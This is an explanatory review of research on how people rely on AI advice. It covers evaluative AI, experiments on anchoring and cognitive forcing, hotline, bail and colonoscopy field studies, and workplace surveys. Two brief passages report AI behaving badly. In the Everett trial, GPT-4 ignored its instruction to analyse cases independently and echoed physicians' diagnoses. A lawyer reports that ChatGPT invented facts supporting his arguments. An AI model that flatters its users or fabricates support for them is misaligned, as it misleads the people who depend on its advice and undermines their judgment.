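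With such a system, the doctor treating the lawyer with abdominal pain could select "ulcer" and see the lawyer's previous ulcer listed as evidence for it and his irregular liver as evidence against it. The doctor could do the same for cirrhosis. The system might narrow the possibilities to a manageable number, but the doctor would decide which to examine.

Miller's argument is based on how people normally explain something puzzling, which is to think of possible causes and then look for evidence for or against each one. A recommendation with an explanation has them work out why the AI reached its answer instead. If they find the answer unconvincing, the explanation offers little help in judging the alternatives. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. It may not suit a radiologist with a hundred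 routine scans to read.

He also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence, because people may like the idea of careful reflection more than they like doing it.

The proposal is difficult in practice because a doctor who hasn't thought of cirrhosis won't ask for the evidence about it, so the system has to suggest that diagnosis. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible diagnoses and lets users add their own or dispute the weight of the evidence, but the top-ranked diagnosis is close to being a recommendation.

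### Tests with members of the public

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding, if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding, if it is false)]

Suppose half of patients with cirrhosis have an irregular liver, compared with 5% of patients with other diagnoses. The ratio is 10, so the weight is positive and the finding supports cirrhosis. A finding that is less common in cirrhosis than in other diagnoses has a negative weight. Adding the weights gives the total support for a diagnosis, but only if the findings are independent.

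The researchers tested the method on house prices. They asked 302 members of the public to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, using features such as age and location. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about that answer. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

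| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average squared error of stated probabilities | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes to finish | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence on every price agreed with far fewer wrong answers than those who saw a recommendation, and took no longer. Their stated probabilities were also slightly more accurate, but they missed a few more correct answers.

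Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, showing evidence on every price would prevent about two agreements with wrong answers per 100 decisions but lose about six correct answers. The gains and losses would be equal if the AI were right about 76% of the time. These are rough estimates, because people would probably rely more on an AI they knew to be better. Le and colleagues also had no group without AI, so some of the 53% who agreed with wrong answers might have made the same mistake without it.

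In a second experiment, 95 other people explained each choice in writing. Those with evidence on every price cited the evidence more often than the other groups. Some noticed that two prices had about equal support, which suggests they had compared alternatives. But for one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone in this group chose medium. So evidence selected by an AI can mislead people as much as a recommendation can.

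*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports less encouraging results from 375 members of the public in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw the AI's estimate, its evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that opened the evidence. The version with buttons followed Miller's proposal most closely because users decided what to look at.

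Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The group with buttons had the worst average error, 0.23 on the measure that Le and colleagues used. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. People in that group took about 52 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for those who worked alone or saw only the AI's estimate. Although they could earn a bonus for accuracy, only 63% opened the evidence in every round.

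Kornowicz also asked participants how they had made their decisions. Those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the people they had judged, such as age or education. Every group with AI mentioned fewer, from 2.0 with only a recommendation down to 1.6 with the buttons. Any kind of AI help, even without a recommendation, may lead people to consider fewer things for themselves. Alternatively, participants with AI may have considered just as many facts but written about the AI instead.

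The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz let people skip it. Each of Kornowicz's participants also made only four estimates, so their scores depended heavily on chance.

Benk and Miller also tested this idea in a word-puzzle experiment. Recommendations left people's accuracy unchanged but lowered their threshold for saying yes. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

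The group that saw a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations had a threshold 0.21 below that of the group without AI. The difference was almost the same for the group that saw only a recommendation (0.19), so the option to explore did not undo the recommendation's effect. Thresholds also fell between the training and test rounds for people who saw a recommendation with or without an explanation, but not for people who only explored the evidence.

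The case for leaving out the recommendation is weaker than these comparisons suggest. The evidence-only group's threshold was also lower than that of the group without AI, by 0.09, though not significantly. It differed from the recommendation-only group's threshold by only 0.10, which could easily be chance given standard errors of 0.06. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task had similar thresholds to those who knew less. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public.

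None of these three experiments recruited professionals, although Miller designed his proposal for people accountable for serious decisions. A doctor who can judge whether a finding matters may get more from a list of evidence than someone guessing a stranger's income. The sepsis physicians could make such judgments and gained nothing measurable from a list of options, but that list didn't include evidence for and against each one.

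### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the AI's answer acts as an anchor, an obvious remedy is to have people decide first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six diagnostic vignettes. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

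| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who asked the AI nothing further | 11% | 33% |

The physicians in the second group scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, and the AI alone scored 87%. Overall scores did not differ statistically significantly between the two orders, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Scores for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis were almost identical.

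Seeing the AI first did not appear to make physicians worse at setting out contrary evidence, though they could have taken that evidence from the AI. The test also favoured seeing the AI first, because the AI was usually right and anchoring on it would tend to help. To measure the harm from anchoring, the researchers would have needed enough cases where the AI was wrong. Among physicians who saw the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted it and fell in 8%.

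The order also changed the advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them. When the AI worked from the case alone, its list contained all three of another physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently first, but it evidently didn't. Physicians who decided first may have protected their own thinking from the AI's influence, but they got a less independent second opinion. A cleaner trial would have the AI analyse the case alone and show physicians the result only after they had answered.

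Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, in which access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points. They attribute the larger gains in their own trial to the design of the collaboration, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. That explanation is plausible, but only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

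Making people commit to an answer first is one form of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick judgments so that people have to think. Other forms make people wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer or show it only on request. In experiments that Miller describes, these three methods slightly reduced over-reliance among members of the public compared with ordinary explanations, but they did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also cites evidence that people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome.

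Forcing methods don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and who may need the most help.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may also make them too attached to their first answer. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. The dermatologists who rated each lesion before seeing the AI's assessment, and then hardly changed their ratings, fit the same pattern. But in Everett's study, all 14 physicians who decided first and then asked the AI nothing further still changed something in their answers. The physicians didn't seem to resent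 the extra step, since 98% of the group that decided first enjoyed using the tool, compared with 96% of the other group. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI, and a routine requirement to write down every diagnosis first might be less popular.

### Signals that show where to look harder

Forcing people to think about every case wastes effort on the cases where the AI is right. Warning them only when its advice looks doubtful is more selective. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician assessed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations.

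Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a confidence score and coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the system averaged their ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

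Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is sizeable, given that flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the team's first trial. If the whole gain came from the three flawed vignettes, physicians with the signals scored about 15 points higher on those. The overall score doesn't show whether it did, or whether the signals also led physicians to reject some sound advice.

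Formal models predict this result if doctors skip checks to save effort, because a warning shows them where checking is worthwhile. But physicians could also have rejected the advice because of a red light, without examining the case further. As in the team's first trial, the score combines how physicians handled contrary evidence with the accuracy of their answers. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to report each part of the score for each colour, or record what physicians looked up.

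The signals also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three LLMs on whether the advice was sound, so the trial didn't test presentation alone. This may work better for planted errors than for natural ones, because an LLM can often recognise a mistake that somebody has inserted into a good answer but may share the mistakes that another model makes by itself. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the system it was rating. If all three were confident in the same wrong diagnosis, the physician would see an orange or green light and have less reason to look for another diagnosis.

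## Systems in daily use and repeated exposure over time

Most of these experiments were brief and had no consequences for real patients or clients. People who see AI recommendations at work every day could grow careless as a system proves reliable, or more watchful as they learn where it fails. Records from a child abuse hotline, courts and hospitals show little blind acceptance, and reliance did not always grow with use. But the records rarely show which alternatives people considered.

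### Call workers who saw the wrong risk score

Workers at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items from government records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to send them for investigation.

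The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could overlook part of a family's history and display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors as an experiment, because children might have been harmed.

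Workers did not follow the score blindly, since how often they investigated cases with the same displayed score depended on whether that score was correct. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with about 30% of other cases with those displayed scores. Some cases deserved the mandatory label but had a displayed score more than 12 points too low. Workers investigated these about as often as cases that carried the label.

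The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were lower than they should have been, compared with 15% of the other families.

The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. Someone using only the call and the family's records would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. But after the tool's launch, the workers investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58% before, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. So they gave the score some weight and still relied on other evidence. The child welfare workers whom Eiermann and colleagues studied often objected that the algorithm lacked context, and in Allegheny County that objection would sometimes have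 been valid.

Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they overruled wrong labels more often, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that they corrected overestimates. They may have been cautious, since an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than leaving a child in danger. The 57% is also not a rate of over-reliance, because researchers can't reproduce the fault for earlier calls and so don't know how many of those families the workers would have investigated without the tool.

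De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the original records and had learned the job without a score. People hired after the launch would lack that experience. The comparison also pools 17 months of decisions, so it can't show whether workers caught fewer errors as they got used to the tool. However, investigations of the highest-risk cases rose in the first month and then stayed higher, which looks more like a single adjustment than growing deference.

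### Judges who depart from the algorithm

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that scores defendants on their age and criminal record. It recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. These figures come from the trial's interim data:

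| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the algorithm recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of hearings when the judge couldn't see them. Showing the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to about three-quarters of hearings, so most of the agreement didn't come from reliance on them. Even when shown the recommendations, the judge rejected almost half of those for cash bail.

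It is hard to tell whether the judge was right to do so, because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation partly solves this problem. Both groups of hearings should contain about the same share of defendants who would offend on a signature bond, so researchers can compare the two error rates without knowing either exactly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Always following them would have led to more errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mostly through needless cash bail. The judge's independence therefore seems to have been justified overall.

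Other courts have had similar results. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The increase in lenient bail decisions that Albright found in Kentucky was larger, perhaps because following a recommendation protected judges from blame.

Evidence from Virginia covers a longer period, though it concerns sentencing rather than bail. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to identify nonviolent offenders who could safely avoid prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a lenient recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation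 influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders who received it avoided incarceration. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find them useful.

Judges had at least one principled reason to depart from the scores. The algorithm gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The risk of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, whereas it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

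When judges depart from an algorithm's recommendation, their own biases can also affect the decision. In the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence, judges were more often lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. Declining reliance also doesn't show that judges have become more open-minded, since a judge who never reads the score has one fewer opinion to consider. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 judges and other legal officials in one US state, where judges routinely ignored a sentencing tool and called it "useless" or "boring". Some didn't know that their courts were supposed to use it.

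### First estimates that move toward the AI

Repeated use may change what people think before they see any advice. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies in which people rated the creditworthiness of companies with help from an AI system. Each study had three sessions, and people's initial estimates became more similar to the AI's advice over time.

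Lee and colleagues describe the participants as "individuals" with varying experience of such decisions, not as credit analysts, so the result may not hold for professionals. Three sessions are also much less exposure than an analyst would get in a month of daily use.

The increased agreement with the AI could reflect learning, since the AI was more accurate than its users. But agreement would also increase if people had just learned to predict the AI's answer. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases that the AI gets wrong. Suppose a company deserves a rating of 60 out of 100, the AI tends to overrate such companies and says 70, and a participant initially says 50. The participant's later estimates for similar companies should approach 60 if they are learning to judge companies, or 70 if they are learning to imitate the AI.

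People's initial estimates, however, were less similar to the AI's advice when they also had another source of information, so they hadn't become closed to other evidence. Lee and colleagues also examined a situation in which the AI could emulate its users' decisions. There, the gap could have narrowed partly because the AI's advice became more like the users' own estimates.

If first estimates drift toward the AI's, the weight of advice won't capture all of the AI's influence. For example, a participant in the first session might estimate 50, see the AI's estimate of 70 and settle on 60. In the third session, the same participant might estimate 66 for a similar company, see 70 again and settle on 68. The weight of advice is 0.5 both times, but the final answer is 10 points from the AI's in the first session and 2 points from it in the third.

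### Colonoscopy on days without AI

The best-known evidence that repeated use changes professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

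Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. In a critical summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera.

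The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and those centres may have had an unusually good few months beforehand. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. If the patients had been comparable and only unaided skill had declined, examinations with AI should have at least matched the old rate. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that there may have been fewer adenomas to find.

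When Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI erodes clinical skills, this was the only study that turned up. Later results are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after they had lost it. The table gives the share of 5,013 examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

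| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but three of them with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Adjusting for which doctor did each examination almost eliminated this group's difference between phases. Among the experienced doctors, the results are still compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points.

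The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in performance in examinations without AI, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls that result reassuring but notes that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

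Even if the Polish decline was real, it shows a loss of skill rather than a loss of openness. Doctors looking for adenomas have to notice them on a screen, not choose between rival diagnoses or decide whether to give one up. They could become worse at spotting growths and remain just as willing to listen to a colleague who disagreed about what one of them was. A doctor who misses an adenoma may have searched less of the bowel, which would at least bear on how doctors look for evidence, or may have looked straight at the growth without recognising it, and the detection rate can't distinguish the two.

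### Four effects that one session can't separate

To find out whether repeated use changes people, researchers have to compare people with different histories of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects for this purpose. Suppose four similar groups of doctors have spent six months diagnosing patients, and researchers test them all on the same day:

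| Past six months | AI on the test day | Correct diagnoses per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 70 |
| No AI | Yes | 80 |
| AI on every case | Yes | 76 |
| AI on every case | No | 66 |

The immediate effect is the difference AI makes for someone who has never used it, here 80 − 70 = 10. The habituation effect is the difference past use makes when the AI is on, here 76 − 80 = −4. The sum of these two is the global effect of having AI all along instead of never, a gain of 6. The skilling effect is the difference past use makes when the AI is off, here 66 − 70 = −4.

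A one-session trial mainly measures the immediate effect. In this example it would show a gain of 10, but not the part that wears off or the loss when the AI is unavailable. Even measuring the habituation effect doesn't show its cause, because the gain could shrink if doctors started accepting wrong advice or ignoring good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which has happened.

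Researchers could use the same comparisons to study openness, by counting how many plausible diagnoses each doctor considers or how often a doctor drops a favoured diagnosis after a contrary test result. The strong claim is that heavy users lose the habit of looking for alternatives even when they work without AI. If that is true, these measures should show a negative skilling effect.

No known study has followed professionals' openness to alternatives for a year or more. Longer studies have instead recorded which calls workers investigated, what sentences judges imposed and how many growths doctors found. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice published since January 2023. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined whether the effects of the advice changed with repeated use or continued after the advice was removed.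 The median number of decisions per person was 28.

Some trials switch the AI on and off from case to case for the same person, as the bail trial did. That person gets less practice with the AI than someone who always has it. Wang and Baiocchi calculate how far such a trial will eventually understate the AI's benefit if people become steadily more inclined to agree with it:

understatement = (1 − p) × (2a − 1) × g

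Here p is the share of cases with AI, a is the AI's accuracy, and g is how much constant use would raise the chance of agreeing with it. If half the cases have AI, the AI is right 90% of the time and constant use would raise agreement by 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit by 8 points (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2). In this model, growing automation bias increases accuracy because the AI is usually right, even though people also accept more of its mistakes. In an earlier analysis of the bail trial, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found no sign that past recommendations affected later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

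Switching the AI on and off can also distort the unaided baseline. In the Polish data, AI seems to have raised detection by about 3 percentage points compared with days without AI over the same period, but detection with AI was about 3 points lower than in the months before anyone had used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier colonoscopy trials may have overstated the AI's benefit in this way.

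To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it on different dates. Five periods produce ten schedules, so the trial needs many participants. In simulations where people gradually became more reliant, the design estimated the AI's average benefit better than switching the AI on and off from case to case only if the trial was large enough. It needed at least 175 participants when past use had a strong influence and about 3,700 when the influence was weak, while the median trial in their review had 89.

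The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same and that colleagues don't influence each other's use of it. LLMs don't fit the first assumption well, because they can adapt to a user's preferences and companies often replace them with new versions. In a year-long trial, researchers could then confuse a change in the doctor with a change in the model. Testing doctors without AI at the end avoids part of this problem, but researchers would still need to record which versions each doctor used.

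## Surveys of professionals who use AI at work

Researchers can ask lawyers, nurses, programmers and salespeople the same survey questions, but the results depend on how well respondents describe their own reasoning.

### What 319 workers reported

The survey that drew the most press attention was *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. It covered 319 people, recruited through an online panel, who used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at work at least once a week. About 72% were under 35, and the largest occupational group, computing and mathematics, made up less than a fifth of the sample.

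Each person described three times they had used AI for work, which gave the researchers 936 usable examples. In 374 of these, people wanted the AI to create something, such as a draft or an image, and in 303 they wanted information. The other 259 involved advice, but that category included improving a text and checking it against rules as well as guidance on a decision. So most of the examples did not involve the kind of AI recommendation a doctor or judge receives.

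For each example, people said whether they had thought critically and explained their answer. They said yes for 59% of the examples. A "yes" could mean very different things, partly because the researchers had illustrated critical thinking with activities as varied as checking the tone of an email and verifying computer code. One teacher noticed that an AI image about hand washing lacked soap dispensers and changed her prompt. A nurse checked an AI-written leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only the nurse looked for outside evidence, and neither account shows whether she or the teacher considered a different approach.

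### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

People also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. The researchers then estimated how each rating was related to saying yes, holding the others constant. Converted from their coefficients into odds, the results were:

| Difference between examples or people | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
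|---|---|
| One point more confidence in the AI | 50% lower |
| One point more confidence in doing the task oneself | 30% higher |
| One point more confidence in evaluating the output | 36% higher |
| One standard deviation more inclined to reflect on work generally | 68% higher |
| One standard deviation more trust in generative AI generally | No clear difference |

For someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, the chance would be 43% if they had one more point of confidence in the AI, or 66% if they instead had one more point of confidence in themselves.

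General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in the AI on the task at hand. This could mean that people decide case by case when to check, an approach that formal models support if people judge the AI's reliability correctly. One respondent asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and gave it no further thought because the task was simple. Others believed that AI tools always gave truthful information, which is much harder to defend. Both count as high confidence in the survey, and there is no way to tell which was more common because nobody tested whether the AI's output was right.

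### From gathering information to checking it

Lee and colleagues also asked how much more or less effort six kinds of thinking had taken with AI than without it. People could skip any that didn't apply.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling or finding facts | 72% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
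| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 16% |

The researchers conclude that effort shifts from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into one's work, and from doing a task to overseeing it. Their evidence is mainly people's written explanations. For example, 111 of the 319 wrote that AI made it easier to find information, and 56 wrote that they had to spend effort verifying it. One lawyer found that ChatGPT tended to invent information that supported whatever point he was making, so he had to check it by hand.

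The ratings support a weaker version of that conclusion. People reported more effort for evaluation more often than for any other activity, but in over half of the examples they still reported less. As people remember it, then, their total effort seems to have fallen while evaluation became a larger share of it.

Many respondents used the AI's answer as one source among several, and 114 checked it against something outside the conversation, such as an official manual, a website or, less often, a colleague. To explain why they had not thought critically, 83 people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative wrote that he could lose his job if he missed his daily quota, which left him little time to think about the AI's answers. Another 58 people had trouble inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the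 subject well enough. Better habits alone would not be enough for them, or for the marketing professionals who reviewed an LLM's code.

### What the survey did not measure

Lee and colleagues surveyed regular AI users and related their critical thinking to their confidence in the AI, not to how much they used it. They didn't test anyone's critical thinking, and they surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't measure a decline in skills. The survey therefore can't support Fortune's (2025) report that relying too much on tools such as ChatGPT was associated with weaker critical thinking, or the suggestion in ScienceBlog's *AI Tools Make Workers Less Critical, More Confident, Microsoft Study Finds* that AI may be eroding essential cognitive skills.

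The misunderstanding comes partly from the paper's warning that people who rarely practise a skill may lose it, and that AI could leave workers less able to solve problems independently. That warning is based on earlier research on automation and skill loss, not on the survey's data. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

Reporting less effort doesn't necessarily mean thinking less, either. The researchers acknowledge that people may have thought just as much but found it easier with help, or may have handed some of the thinking to the AI. Some also confused the effort of the whole task with the effort of thinking critically about it. For example, a lawyer who used to spend an hour finding cases and ten minutes weighing them might now find them in five minutes and still weigh them for ten. That lawyer could truthfully report much less effort while being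 just as open to the other side's argument.

### Baldeo's study of regular users

Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University, had 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada do simulated work tasks with AI. According to AfroTech, she recruited working adults through LinkedIn, professional networks, online forums and direct invitations, and looked for people who already used AI in their jobs. They worked in fields such as technology, consulting, finance and healthcare. The tasks included ranking competing projects, planning with incomplete information and revising a solution when new constraints appeared. Participants could use any LLM however they liked.

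Baldeo's main results concern how people felt about their work, although revising a plan when circumstances change is close to one of the four behaviours that make up engagement with alternatives. Participants carried out the tasks, but they reported their own reliance on AI, their confidence, their sense of ownership and whether they had substantially changed the AI's output, as the news article *Speed vs. Depth* describes. Those who relied on AI more were less confident in their ability to reason independently, while those who changed or rejected more of its suggestions were more confident. ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026), the company Baldeo runs, reported that 58% agreed that "AI did most of the thinking".

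Someone who knows a subject well is likely to edit AI output more and to feel more confident, even if editing does not itself raise confidence. Light editing does not prove that someone accepted the output carelessly. Baldeo also did not compare AI users with people working without AI, according to *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence*.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured reliance by comparing the wording of participants' actual answers with the wording of the AI's advice, and found a different pattern. Participants whose answers were more similar to the advice were afterwards more confident in both the AI and themselves. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed answers but did not check the AI's output thoroughly and missed key information. The two studies asked about confidence differently, so they don't directly contradict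 each other, but low confidence is not a dependable sign of heavy reliance.

Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that the journal opened an investigation into Baldeo's study after critics questioned its design, data analysis and ethics approval. Baldeo has since given the journal proof of approval from a Canadian ethics board. According to Retraction Watch, critics also pointed out that the bars in one chart did not match their labels, and that the study never measured "executive function" (the mental abilities used in planning and self-control), though its title uses the term.

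In July 2026 Baldeo released an expanded version with updated charts and a narrower interpretation. ID Quotient Advisory Group's *Study Suggests That AI May Act as a "Cognitive Amplifier"* (2026) states that the study does not claim to show cognitive decline. The company will not release individual participants' interactions with the AI, so outsiders can't check participants' accounts of their editing against what they did. Until the investigation is settled, the study is weak evidence even about confidence.

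### Three surveys at a German campus

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology three times over about six months. This allowed them to look for change, which a single survey can't do, but the groups were small and their membership changed:

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
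|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Not students | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Felt able to check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |

Some people left the study and others joined, but the researchers do not report how many. The totals imply that at least 15 people in the second survey were new and that at least 13 people from the second survey did not take part in the third, but the true numbers could be much higher.

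People's confidence that they could check difficult answers fell while daily AI use rose, but the share of students also rose, from 43% to 61%. A later group with more students might feel less able to check difficult work even if no individual's confidence had changed. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group without AI and describe the work as a pilot that can't establish causes.

Participants also described the steps they took to solve difficult or complex problems. By the third survey, the most common sequence was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then work further on the answer. The share who chose it rose from 14% to 39%, while the share who started with ChatGPT rose from 5% to 17%. The group was small, so the second increase was from one person to four. Most participants still consulted books and other people, so they hadn't come to depend on ChatGPT alone.

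Unlike the other two studies, this one tested whether people got the right answer. Everyone was given four mathematics problems, from "What is 20% of 150?" to maximising profit under constraints. Overall accuracy barely changed (75%, 76% and 72%). On the profit problem, the share who asked ChatGPT rose from 41% to 64%, and the share who thought their solution was correct rose from 64% to 94%.

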